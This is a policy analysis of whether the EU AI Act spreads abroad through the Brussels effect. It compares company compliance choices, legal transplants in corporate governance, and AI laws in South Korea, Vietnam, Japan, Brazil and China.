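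According to Brookings' 2022 analysis *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, EU lawmakers gave the Brussels effect as a reason to pass the Act quickly, and many policymakers believed that the first large jurisdiction to regulate AI broadly would gain a lasting economic advantage. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, argued that Europe might lose its advantage instead. The hopeful view depends on buyers trusting regulated products more. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that companies cannot vouch for their own AI products well enough, so regulation helps them to sell. If buyers prefer products that meet strict rules, other countries have a commercial reason to tighten theirs.

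### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford expects an EU rule to spread only when five conditions hold: the market is large, the regulator can enforce its rules, the rules are strict, their targets cannot easily move away, and products are costly to vary by market.

*Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (Mok, 2025) argues that the size of the EU market, about 450 million consumers, matters as much for AI as it did for earlier digital services. Mok is more worried about other governments, many of which now want national AI companies and models trained on their own languages. If they succeed, more of the world's AI will come from companies that sell little or nothing in Europe, and the AI Act will give those companies no reason to change. The largest American developers do sell there, so the size of the EU market still matters to them.

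Enforcement is largely untested. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls only since 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Schwab and colleagues report a warning that the AI Office has too few resources, which may leave the companies to lead the implementation of the Code of Practice. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) wrote in September that many of the issues most important to providers remained unclear. The Act's procedure is also slow. Crum points out that regulators normally identify a risk, hear the company's response and let it fix the problem before they consider a fine.

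The EU's rules also have to be stricter than everyone else's, because otherwise a company that met its home rules would already meet the European ones and would not have to change anything. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States unlikely to legislate more strictly than the EU. That is still true of federal law, but less so of state law. The EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state, but Illinois will require a yearly compliance audit by an outside auditor. A developer that hires auditors in 2028 and publishes the results worldwide may therefore be responding to Illinois law as much as to EU law.

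Bradford's fourth condition is that the rule applies to something inelastic, meaning that it cannot easily move out of the regulator's reach. Consumers, unlike capital, mostly cannot move, and a European hospital will not leave Europe to buy a less regulated AI system. Siegmann and Anderljung add that buyers must tolerate somewhat higher prices or lower quality, or the European market will shrink until companies are willing to leave it. Crum notes that users can replace one AI model with another fairly easily, which suggests that buyers will not tolerate much. But every substitute sold in Europe must meet the same rules, so switching helps a buyer only if the rival complies more cheaply.

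The fifth condition is non-divisibility, which means the company cannot cheaply make one version for Europe and another for everyone else. Researchers disagree most about this condition. Crum argues that AI does not meet it. A social network loses value if its owner splits it by country, but an AI system in a car or a medical device has no such network, and many smartphone apps already differ between countries. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the answer to vary by product. They thought companies were likely to sell a single EU-compliant version of medical devices, some legal software and some systems for managing workers worldwide, but less likely to do so with credit scoring, where markets are already regional.

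Companies have offered different versions of a product in different jurisdictions before. Since March 2024 Apple has let iPhone users in the EU install apps from rival app stores, as the EU's Digital Markets Act requires, but it has not offered American users the same choice. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, also mentions companies that responded to EU rules by making Europe-only versions of their products.

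### One version or two

Suppose that a company has decided to sell in the EU. It will then pay for a version that meets the EU's rules whatever it does elsewhere, so that cost drops out of the comparison. One worldwide standard pays when

D > c × R

- **D** is the extra yearly cost of running two versions instead of one.
- **R** is the company's yearly revenue in places that do not require the strict version.
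- **c** is the share of that revenue that the company would lose by applying the strict rule there anyway, through higher running costs, later releases or customers who prefer a product with fewer limits.

Christoph (2026) argues in words, in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, that EU requirements will likewise spread if meeting them costs less than keeping a separate regime for each jurisdiction. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, D is large when a rule affects a basic feature of a product, because the developer has to split the work early, which they call "early forking", and then maintain two sets of technology.

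The figures below are invented for a developer that earns $10 billion a year outside the places with strict rules.

| | Documentation | Safety measures built into the model |
|---|---|---|
| What a second version involves | A shorter set of documents for other markets | Training, testing and maintaining another model |
| D | $2 million | $300 million |
| c | 0.1% | 1% |
| c × R | $10 million | $100 million |
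| Cheaper choice | Two versions | One worldwide version |

The developer in the example would lose $10 million by publishing full documentation everywhere, because rivals and lawyers can read it too. That is a small sum for such a company, but a second set of documents is cheaper, at $2 million. If the developer applied the same safety measures everywhere, it would lose $100 million from customers annoyed by a model that refuses too many requests, but it still prefers that to paying for a second model.

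Both results depend on the assumed costs. If the safety measures cost 5 percent of revenue, above the break-even point of 3 percent, the loss would be $500 million and the company would build two models. For documentation the break-even point is 0.02 percent, so a developer that thinks openness will do it almost no harm would publish the same documents everywhere. If customers elsewhere value the strict version, as Crum suggests they might, c is negative and a single version is more profitable, however little it costs to make two.

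R also shrinks whenever another jurisdiction adopts the rule. If enough jurisdictions adopted it to cut R from $10 billion to $1 billion, full disclosure elsewhere would cost the developer $1 million, less than a second set of documents would cost. So when legislatures copy a rule, companies become more likely to adopt it worldwide by choice. The effect could be large in the United States, where three big states already have similar laws.

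The formula leaves out a third choice, staying out of the strict market or entering it late. Meta chose this for some of its models in 2024. Delay can be attractive for an AI developer because a model soon becomes outdated. The developer can release the model elsewhere first and bring it to Europe once the paperwork is ready, without building a separate version.

### Documents and models

Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement between Joel Christoph, a researcher at Harvard, and M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, a Kenyan AI safety research group, over whether the AI Act will reach beyond Europe as the EU's data protection law did. In April 2026 Christoph argued that nobody can assume it will. Companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process personal data to comply with the data protection law, and afterwards they had no economic reason to keep a weaker system for other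 countries. An AI company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the documents that go with it, giving European customers the full risk assessment and others the legal minimum. Running two tiers is cheap because the expensive part, building the model, is already done.

Iradukunda argued in October 2025 that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice all apply to the model itself, not to the products that other companies build on it. Adapting a model for each market would be costly, so the companies that signed the Code would adopt its measures as their worldwide baseline. Christoph accepts part of this argument. He makes an exception for the most capable general-purpose models, because the rules may eventually force changes to the models themselves. He thinks the EU could shape how companies build these models if it specifies the changes early enough.

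In the formula, Christoph is describing a small D and Iradukunda a large one, and they can both be right about different duties. A developer can easily confine its incident reports to the AI Office, but it can't confine protection against theft in the same way, because a thief who copies a model's files from a data centre in Texas has the same model that Europeans use. Tests for dangerous capabilities fall somewhere between. A developer that has run them knows the results wherever it releases the model, but it could release the model in other countries before finishing the tests.

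Safeguards against misuse are harder to classify. Some are trained into the model, which then declines to help with a weapon. Others are separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, and a developer could easily set these differently for each country. The claim that the Code works at the level of the model is therefore strongest for security and training, and weaker for filters.

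The formula does not show how large these costs are, and outsiders seldom see the figures. Uniform behaviour would not prove European influence either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety policies before the EU's Code existed, so a developer that treats all its customers alike may be continuing what it already did. Better evidence would be a measure that a developer introduced because of the Code and then applied to customers outside Europe, where no law required it.

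Christoph is more hopeful about documents in his February article than in his April one, because he considers a company that has to satisfy several regulators. He imagines a compliance team deciding whether to write its first EU safety report for Europe alone or in a form that regulators elsewhere could use. If the AI Office set a standard summary listing the version tested, the evaluators' access and methods, and the hazards covered, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read it without ordering another test. Without a common format, the team might have to prepare five packages. Regulators can therefore raise or lower D by how they design their forms. Early guidance also matters, because companies without clear guidance build temporary systems for each jurisdiction that are expensive to merge later.

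He expects this to work best in countries that import AI. A government that hopes to build an AI industry may prefer its own testing regime, even at a higher cost, because running it trains local experts. Such rivalry between states makes a common standard harder to reach, but does not necessarily weaken the rules.

### What companies say about the Act

The best-known measurement of the Brussels effect in AI comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and draws on 2,973 companies worldwide and more than 100,000 data points. The dataset combines public disclosures with companies' survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. Of the companies that cite the AI Act, 47 percent have their headquarters outside the EU. The Foundation described the effect as visible but not yet broad, and strongest where companies have most to gain from aligning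 with the Act.

The percentage is easy to misread because few companies cite the Act. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, a Euronews article by Hajdari, reports that only 13 percent of the companies have a formal AI governance framework, and 53 percent of those refer to the Act. That is roughly 205 companies, about 96 of them based outside the EU. So about 3 percent of all the companies in the dataset are non-EU companies that cite the Act.

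About 34 companies in the foreign group, or 35 percent, are American, and just over half of those are in information technology. One in five American information technology companies in the dataset cites the Act, the highest rate of any American sector. But that rate is based on about 18 companies, and the dataset includes many kinds of business besides AI developers.

A mention of the Act shows that a company knows about it and thinks its investors or customers will want to hear about it. It doesn't show that the company applies the Act to customers outside Europe, which a de facto Brussels effect requires. The Act covers any organisation whose AI systems people in the EU use, as Hajdari's article explains after first describing the foreign companies as having no legal obligation to follow it. Many of these companies may therefore be citing a law that binds their European business, which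 they would do even if they ran a laxer system everywhere else.

Citing the Act is also weak evidence of what a company does in practice. The foreign companies that cite it do better than EU companies on the basics, such as having an AI strategy and board oversight. The Act may have influenced them, or large, well-organised companies may be the most likely to sell in Europe and write about its laws. Checks on AI systems themselves are much rarer. Across the whole dataset, 72 percent of companies do not assess their AI's impact, according to Thomson Reuters. Only 12.4 percent have a policy that requires a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how the review should happen.

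Tracking how companies revise their documents over time can reveal more about causes than a single survey. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of privacy policies from 11 AI developers in five countries, up to August 2025, along with 115 related documents. They compared each version with the one before, found 3,463 changes to sentences, and set these against a timeline of product launches and regulators' decisions.

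Launches and regulatory action were the main causes of change, though companies often responded to regulators only after a delay. Some developers also replaced the name of a law with a vaguer phrase. Mentions of a law can therefore fall while its influence stays the same, and counting them can miss laws that a company obeys without naming.

The study provides more evidence about splitting by market than about the reach of the AI Act. Tao and colleagues had to collect separate regional versions of some documents, such as OpenAI's privacy policy for Europe, so at least one leading developer already keeps two sets of documents, as Christoph's argument implies. But the contents of a privacy policy depend mainly on data protection law, and the data end in the month when the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began. Even if the Act had changed how developers test their models, these texts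 would show little of it. Safety frameworks and the reports that developers publish with new models would be better evidence of such changes.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU postponed much of its AI Act while researchers were still looking for the Act's influence abroad. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, moved the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, from August 2026 to December 2027. The deadline for AI that serves as a safety component in other products moved back a year, to August 2028. Member states also have until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, the supervised schemes in which companies can test new systems. The Omnibus added one prohibition, on AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, and companies have to comply by December 2026.

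Writers disagree about why the EU delayed its AI rules. The law firm King & Spalding attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* argues that this was not the only reason, and cites a Reuters report that the Commission proposed the delay after large technology companies objected. American officials were pressing for changes to digital rules at the same time, and some European governments and companies wanted a pause for their own reasons.

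The missing standards made the original date awkward, but they did not force the EU to delay, because the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies are late. The Commission chose to give companies more time, and presented the package partly as protection for Europe's competitiveness. Fear of falling behind probably did influence the decision.

The Omnibus is still weak evidence of a race to the bottom, because it mostly changed dates and left the duties in place. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act is too demanding, criticised the EU in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) for delaying the duties without fixing the Act's design. A company that could not comply because a standard did not exist may still be waiting for that standard in December 2027. If the EU postpones the duties again or cuts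 them, the evidence of a race to the bottom will be much stronger.

The delay also makes the Brussels effect harder to test. Siegmann and Anderljung expected worldwide compliance mainly for high-risk products, which they estimated at 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. The Omnibus postponed the duties on those products, so until the end of 2027 nobody can observe how companies respond once the duties are in force. The Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risks.

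### Governments that advertise light rules

Some governments present light regulation as an attraction. Britain called its 2023 policy paper *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. Mok summarises its aim as prevailing over China, partly by removing regulatory barriers. The plan also proposes exporting American AI technology to allied countries. By August 2025 many countries were moving away from binding rules on AI, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

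Fear of losing ground to such countries had already contributed to calls in Europe to pause the AI Act. In June 2026 the FII Institute (2026), a Saudi foundation that runs investor conferences, asked whether being first to regulate had been the right goal, and pointed to innovation in the United States, the Gulf states and Asia. The institute promotes investment in the Gulf, so it has an interest in that argument, but many people in Europe were already asking the same question.

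Schwab and colleagues found that, outside the EU, the only texts that would legally require model providers to evaluate their models, assess severe risks and report incidents are unfinished bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. Jurisdictions with more developed AI industries have preferred voluntary rules. This pattern would fit competition, since a government might well hesitate to burden AI companies it could lose to other jurisdictions.

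A country without AI companies would have reason to want strict rules even if investors did not compare countries. It has no domestic industry lobbying against the bill, and it faces the risks of foreign models while sharing little of the profits. Schwab and colleagues raise the relationship as a question that their data cannot answer. To show competition, a researcher would need to find governments changing their plans when a particular rival did, as Hong Kong and Singapore did over voting rights.

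Few governments had binding safety duties for AI developers, so competing governments had little to weaken. Competition is more likely to make governments delay passing such duties, an effect lawyers call regulatory chill. This is harder to detect than a repeal because a bill that is never introduced leaves no record. New York and Illinois, however, both legislated despite federal pressure not to.

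### Whether companies move

Europe's weak position in AI is poor evidence that strict law drives companies away, though it is often cited as proof. The EU AI Act Newsletter notes that the Act is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because many of its provisions have not yet taken effect. Europe's shortage of large AI companies is also older than the Act, and energy costs and the supply of venture capital are at least as plausible as causes.

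Current laws give frontier developers little reason to relocate. A company that moved from San Francisco to Austin would still have to follow California's law if it offered its models to Californians, and one that left Europe would still have duties on its European sales. Staying also costs little. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest developer subject to the law's strictest duties, and moving a research laboratory would cost far more. OpenAI warned of departures in 2024 but later endorsed the Illinois bill, which requires audits.

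Companies have found easier ways to respond than relocating, such as delaying or withholding releases in Europe. Withholding a model deprives European users of a product, but it does not move a laboratory or an investment. Governments do compete hard for data centres, which can go almost anywhere with enough power, by offering subsidies, land and quick permits. A law about safety frameworks has little effect on that competition because it barely changes the price of electricity.

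No law in force in the EU or the three American states prevents a developer from training a model, however large. A jurisdiction that banned or capped training would be regulating an activity that companies could move elsewhere, so its position would be closer to Hong Kong's in 2013. Companies would also have more reason to leave as the rule became more costly to obey, so the mild effects of today's disclosure laws are a poor guide to the effects of stricter laws.

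The state laws make a better test possible. Their strictest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, much as Korea's board reforms applied only to companies with more than two trillion won in assets. Researchers could compare where developers above and below the revenue threshold hire staff, train models and first release them, before and after each law took effect. But few developers are near the threshold, so the comparison may have to rely on individual cases and on what companies told investors at the time about why they moved.

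## How borrowed rules change in the receiving country

A country that adopts a foreign rule, whether through pressure, copying or competition, has to apply it with its own courts, officials and companies. Some countries rewrite the rule first, and others enact it almost word for word. Watson and Legrand disagreed about whether it is still the same rule in its new country. Economists have asked whether the way a country adopted foreign law affects how well its legal system works later.

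### The transplant effect

In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) studied how 49 countries first acquired a comprehensive formal legal system, mostly in the nineteenth century. Ten of them, including England, France and Germany, developed their law largely at home, and the other 39 received it from abroad. The researchers called a receiving country "receptive" if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles, as in Australia, where settlers brought that knowledge with them. By this standard, 11 of the 39 were receptive.

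A borrowed law could count as adapted with few changes to its text, but only if lawmakers had made an informed choice. Japan's first drafts followed French law, but the drafters later turned to German law for the final civil code and left room for local custom. Colombia copied a Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. One of its few changes was to drop the rule that the state must approve new corporations. It restored the rule decades later, when most other countries had already relaxed theirs. South Korea and Taiwan received Japan's codes while they were Japanese colonies, so laws that Japan had chosen carefully count as unreceptive transplants there.

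The outcome they measured was "legality", an index of how well legal institutions work. It combines ratings from 1980 to 1995 of the courts' efficiency, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government will seize property or break contracts. Their main estimate is:

Legality = 16.73 − 3.02 U − 2.06 F + 4.27 O

- **U** is 1 for an unreceptive transplant and 0 otherwise.
- **F** is 1 if the country's law belongs to the French family.
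- **O** is 1 if the country belonged to the OECD at the start of 1994.

Colombia was an unreceptive transplant of French-family law outside the OECD, so its predicted legality score is 11.65. Chile was in the same categories except that it was receptive, and its predicted score is 14.67. The gap is about 70 percent of a standard deviation of the countries' scores. Receptive transplants did about as well as countries that had developed their own law. Countries with higher legality scores also tended to have higher incomes, and the three scholars calculated that a receptive Colombia would have had an income per head of about $3,785 in 1994 instead of $1,400.

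The result held when they reclassified disputed cases such as Spain and the United States, and the effect was larger with a different set of ratings from 1997 and 1998. They also compared how well each country's statutes protected shareholders and creditors on paper, and found no significant difference between receptive and unreceptive transplants. Reading the statutes would therefore not have shown which legal systems worked. Most comparisons of AI laws also rely on the texts, which is a reason to treat them with caution.

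The evidence that adaptation itself helps is thinner than the headline figure suggests. Only six countries count as having adapted the law they borrowed, and two of them, Italy and the Netherlands, were also familiar with it. Only Argentina, Chile, Israel and Japan adapted the law without being familiar with it. Outside the OECD, the estimate is based on comparing three receptive countries with 24 unreceptive ones. Most of the 24 had been colonies, and colonial rule may have damaged their institutions in ways largely unrelated to how they received their law.

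The study also covers whole legal systems about a century after they arrived, so its figures cannot be applied to a single code or statute. It is useful here because it distinguishes between choosing a foreign rule knowingly and merely receiving it. Governance codes provide examples of such choices for one rule, the requirement that some directors be independent.

### Independent directors in Germany

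The role of independent director comes from countries where companies have a single board. In Germany's two-board system, nobody may sit on both the management board and the supervisory board. Hopt (2016), in *The German Law of and Experience with the Supervisory Board*, traces this system to the 1870s, when the state stopped overseeing companies itself and required them to set up supervisory boards instead. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, staff and unions now hold half the seats on the supervisory board.

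Germany kept comply or explain and gave it a statutory basis in 2002. It also kept the principle that supervisors should be independent, but the *German Corporate Governance Code* applies it only to the shareholders' representatives. More than half of them should be independent of the company and its management. If one shareholder controls the company, only two need to be independent of that shareholder, or one on a board of six or fewer. If a company with a controlling shareholder has a supervisory board of 20, ten of whom represent shareholders, at least six of those ten should therefore be independent of the company and its management, and at least two should be independent of the controlling shareholder.

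Both changes have local reasons. Statute fixes the employees' seats, so a voluntary code could not give them to outsiders. German companies also tend to have dominant owners, and across Europe such ownership was associated with slower adoption of independence rules. The three largest shareholders hold more than half the equity in 62 percent of German companies, against 20 percent in Britain and 17 percent in the United States (Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger, 2026, *The Governance System of Germany*).

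The paper still calls Germany an outlier because its code lets each supervisory board decide how many fully independent members are appropriate. But countries that exported the rule also relax it for companies with a dominant owner. American listing rules require a majority of independent directors but exempt companies in which one holder has more than half the votes. The French code lowers the usual share of independent directors from half to a third in controlled companies.

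The German version is at least easy for large companies to accept. Of the 38 that Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger examined, 18 stated in their own declarations that they complied with the whole code for 2025, up from 11 of 37 in 2021. Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger also note that no company reported departing from the recommendations added or revised in 2022, which may mean that these merely described what large companies already did.

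A gap in Germany's corporate governance code favours controlling owners. The code limits how many supervisory seats a manager may hold elsewhere but does not mention running two companies at once. Porsche and Volkswagen, which belong to the same group, shared a chief executive from September 2022 to December 2025. This created an obvious conflict of interest but did not count as a departure from the code.

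### Japan's code for growth

Large Japanese companies traditionally promoted employees to the board, and some boards had more than 30 members. Most directors were the chief executive's subordinates, so few were likely to challenge him. A separate board of statutory auditors checked the accounts and the legality of decisions, but its members could not vote at directors' meetings.

Japan first tried the American model, letting companies from 2002 replace their auditors with three board committees, each with a majority of outside directors. Fewer than 3 percent of listed companies did so, reportedly because managers did not want outsiders deciding on appointments and pay (Goto, *Recent Boardroom Reforms in Japan and the Roles of Outside / Independent Directors*). A later proposal to require every listed company to have one outside director failed, mostly because industry groups opposed it.

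Japan's government turned instead to the British "comply or explain" approach. Under the 2014 Companies Act reform, a listed company without an outside director had to explain why appointing one would be inappropriate. Having outside auditors was not a sufficient reason. Most companies found it hard to write a credible explanation, so the rule came close to a requirement. This was stricter than the British version, because companies under the Cadbury Code never had to argue that complying would be harmful.

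Japan's corporate governance code of 2015 went further and called for two independent directors, a modest number by British standards. Its drafters wanted companies to take more risks and grow, whereas the Cadbury committee had wanted to restore trust in company accounts. For *Japan's Corporate Governance Code 2015–2021*, Buchanan interviewed managers at six companies. A director at one of the smaller ones recalled that many of the concepts "seemed translated", though he had come to accept the code as useful. Buchanan thinks managers generally accepted it because most of its ideas were already current in Japan.

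The rules then tightened. The 2018 revision told companies to reduce the shares they held in one another and pressed most of them to set up independent committees on appointments and pay. The 2021 revision set higher standards for companies seeking to join the top section of the Tokyo exchange, including a board at least one-third independent. Since March 2021 the Companies Act has made an outside director mandatory for large listed companies. A weak version of a foreign rule was therefore the first step towards a stronger one. Foreign institutional investors, who had bought many of the shares that Japanese banks sold after the crash of the 1990s, were among those who wanted more independent boards.

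### Two sets of monitors in China

China borrowed from both German and American corporate governance and kept the results side by side for two decades. Its Company Law of 1993 gave companies a supervisory board, as in Germany, with a share of the seats for employees. Unlike a German supervisory board, the Chinese board cannot appoint or dismiss managers, which Hopt considers a fundamental difference. In 2001 the securities regulator added independent directors on the American model and required listed companies to fill a third of their boards with them by mid-2003.

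Chinese companies then had two bodies to oversee the managers, and neither could remove them. In most companies the state or another dominant shareholder had enough votes to choose the members of both. In 2021 a court held five independent directors of Kangmei Pharmaceutical, which had falsified its accounts, liable for 5 to 10 percent of about 2.5 billion yuan in damages. Some independent directors of other companies resigned soon afterwards.

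China's revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, lets companies replace the supervisory board with an audit committee of directors, and the regulator told listed companies to do so by January 2026. China had adapted each borrowed institution slightly but did not reconcile them for more than 20 years, because adding an institution is politically easier than abolishing one that already has members and staff.

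### Four AI laws beside the EU's

Four texts from Asia and Latin America show how much the EU's AI Act changes when other jurisdictions draw on it or legislate after it. The table compares the parts that matter most for frontier developers. The Brazilian column describes the bill the Senate passed in December 2024.

| | EU | South Korea | Vietnam | Japan | Brazil (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
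| Risk tiers | Banned, high-risk, duties to inform users, the rest | "High-impact" systems, with separate rules for generative AI | High, medium and low, plus a list of banned acts | None | Excessive (banned), high, the rest |
| Powerful models | General-purpose AI models, with stricter duties from 10²⁵ operations | Systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | No separate class | No separate class | General-purpose systems, with extra duties if the risk is systemic |
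| Main safety duties on developers | Evaluate models, reduce severe risks, report incidents | Assess and reduce risks, prepare for incidents | Fix, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident | Cooperate with government policy | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Maximum fine | 7% of worldwide turnover, or 3% for model providers | ₩30 million | Left to a decree | None | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation |

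South Korea's AI Framework Act resembles the EU's AI Act most in its vocabulary. Its "high-impact" category covers many of the same areas as the EU's "high-risk" category, such as hiring, credit and health care, and large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. But CEPA points out that the Korean law does not require outside inspection before a product goes on sale. A January 2026 government decree sets the threshold for the safety duties at 10²⁶ operations, so Korea combined a European structure with the American threshold.

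The fines differ most. Korea's maximum is about €21,000, according to CEPA, while the maximum for a provider of a general-purpose model in the EU is at least €15 million, about 700 times as much. A developer that neglects its safety duties in Korea generally faces a fine only if it also ignores an order to correct the problem. The Korean ministry in charge has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

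Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, follows the EU in sorting systems by risk and in separating providers, who put a system on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work. The law firm Baker McKenzie calls it a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect, but its comparison also shows substantial changes. Providers classify their own systems, and the prime minister issues a list of the high-risk systems that need certification before use. The bans are broader and vaguer than the EU's, which gives officials more discretion. Most duties fall on providers and deployers, and developers have few beyond responding to incidents.

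The Vietnamese law also differs from the EU's by trying to attract investment directly, through a development fund, tax breaks and lighter procedures for testing new products. Parliament had included AI provisions in a mid-2025 law on the digital technology industry. They took effect on 1 January 2026, and the new law replaced them only two months later. Vietnam has also adapted European data protection rules. Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Global norms and regional innovation*, describe "selective translation" across Southeast Asia, where states widely adopted rules on consent and individual rights but disagreed over whether data must stay in the country. Vietnam also put AI provisions in its 2025 data protection law, whereas the EU keeps its data protection law separate from its AI Act.

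Japan borrowed the least from the EU's AI Act, so little that its 2025 act on promoting AI research and use is hardly a transplant. The Japanese act has no risk tiers, bans or fines. It set up a headquarters under the prime minister, directs businesses to cooperate with government measures, and lets the government look into harmful uses and issue guidance.

Brazil's bill stays closest to the EU AI Act. It bans some uses, regulates high-risk ones and covers general-purpose AI. It also tries to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights, according to Almada's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025). Its limits on fines come from Brazil's own data protection law. According to CEPA, industry pressure had weakened some of the high-risk provisions by the time the bill reached the lower house. The bill was still not law at the end of July 2026.

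### Chinese rules and company commitments

China's binding AI rules borrow little from the West. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Official guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks to test for, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". China is stricter on this point than American states, none of which requires developers to register a chatbot before release, but the purpose is mainly to control what the chatbot says.

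China's voluntary rules look more like those abroad. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised to set up safety teams, have testers try to make their models misbehave, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about their models. Much of this is also in the Seoul commitments of seven months earlier, but the Chinese text does not ask companies to publish a safety framework or name a level of risk at which they would stop. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published a framework that comes closer to Western ones. It covers biological and cyber threats and loss of control, and sets "red lines" that developers should not cross and "yellow lines" that warn when they are getting close.

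Some evidence suggests that Chinese organisations borrowed from Western ones, but it is incomplete. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, so there was certainly contact, and the order of the dates also fits borrowing. Identical wording is the best evidence of borrowing among stewardship codes and American statutes, but it is little help when the texts are in different languages. Chinese organisations could also have adopted testing and safety teams independently, since these are fairly obvious measures and Chinese regulators already required assessments before Seoul.

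In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI, including systems that copy themselves without approval and systems that help make weapons. A Chinese framework with similar red lines may draw on a text that Chinese researchers helped write.

A better test of borrowing would follow people as well as texts. The legal scholar Holger Spamann traced borrowing between legal systems partly through treatise writers, most of whom had trained in the countries whose law they drew on. Researchers could likewise check where the drafters of Chinese frameworks trained. Spamann also cautions that copied legal materials need not change the substance of the law. In China, the legally binding duties concern the state's own priorities, and the provisions closest to Western practice are mostly voluntary.

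### How many copies the AI Act has

CEPA argued in 2025 that few countries had followed the EU's AI Act. It found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and that Peru had two laws that resemble the EU's but may lack the means of enforcement. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Japan had chosen lighter approaches. Switzerland planned to adjust its existing laws to fit the Council of Europe's AI convention. Norway was adopting the AI Act, but this was hardly voluntary, since its treaty with the EU commits it to adopting most single-market law.

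CEPA gives three reasons why other governments are reluctant to copy the EU AI Act. The Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one text that even European lawyers find hard to follow. The EU moved before the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe had finished their own work. And the Act makes companies pay for assessments before they sell anything, which deters governments that see more benefit than danger in AI.

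The count has since changed in both directions. Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended. Colorado has replaced its 2024 law, which, according to Almada, American lawyers had described as influenced by the EU. Kazakhstan adopted a law in November 2025 with risk levels and banned uses, and Vietnam's law took effect in March 2026.

The number of countries that have copied the EU's rules depends mainly on what counts as a copy. If a copy must include binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models and fines based on turnover, no country outside the EU's own legal area has one in force. If it needs only risk tiers and separate duties for providers and deployers, Vietnam clearly qualifies, Kazakhstan probably does, and South Korea does in part. Schwab and colleagues found that jurisdictions outside the EU define general-purpose AI mostly in guidance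 and strategies, where a definition has few consequences.

The case that the EU has wide influence on AI rules rests on shared concepts. Almada points to the common tools of risk regulation and to the OECD's definition of an AI system, though that definition shows the OECD's influence more than the EU's. Okolo and Raji (2026) report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that some of the wording in the African Union's 2024 AI strategy resembles the AI Act's. But the strategy sorts risks into its own four categories: environmental, system-level, structural, and risks to African values. The environmental category reflects the continent's experience of pollution from mining and oil.

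According to Almada, regulators who use the same concepts can learn from one another's successes and mistakes, but if every country relies on those concepts, a technical change that makes one law obsolete may make the others obsolete too.

### Fitting the rule or weakening it

A country may change a borrowed rule because the original does not suit its circumstances, or because someone wants to remove the binding requirements. The transplant effect study cannot separate these motives, since a government that weakens a foreign rule after careful research has still made an informed choice. More useful evidence is whether the new version serves the same purpose by other means, who asked for the change, and whether the stated reason is consistent with the country's other laws.

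Vietnam seems mostly to have adapted its treatment of developers sensibly to its circumstances. It hosts no frontier developer, and its officials would struggle to inspect one in California, but they can reach companies that sell or use AI systems in Vietnam. For high-risk systems, the law makes the deployer compensate a victim first, then lets it recover the money from the provider or developer if their contracts allow it. A patient harmed by a hospital's software can claim from the hospital, which helps the patient in a way that a duty on a distant developer might not. The rule does nothing about a model that helps someone build a weapon, because there may be no deployer to sue.

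South Korea's fines are harder to explain as adaptation to local conditions. The country has several companies that train large models, and its data protection law allows fines of up to 3 percent of revenue. In August 2025, regulators fined the telecoms company SK Telecom about ₩135 billion for a data leak. The ₩30 million limit on AI fines therefore does not reflect a national habit of small fines. The likelier reason is that the government wants to build up a domestic AI industry, which CEPA describes as the act's playbook. Officials would call that a local need, and in a sense it is, but it is a need of the regulated companies rather than of the people the safety duties are meant to protect.

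Germany and Japan changed the rule on independent directors for mixed reasons. Germany had to adapt it to employees' legal right to board seats, but that right doesn't explain why only two members need to be independent of a controlling owner. In Japan, industry groups asked for the weaker version, but the rule still became strict after foreign investors and the stock exchange kept pressing for it. CEPA expects that a serious AI accident could similarly lead governments to return to the EU's text, because it is ready to use.

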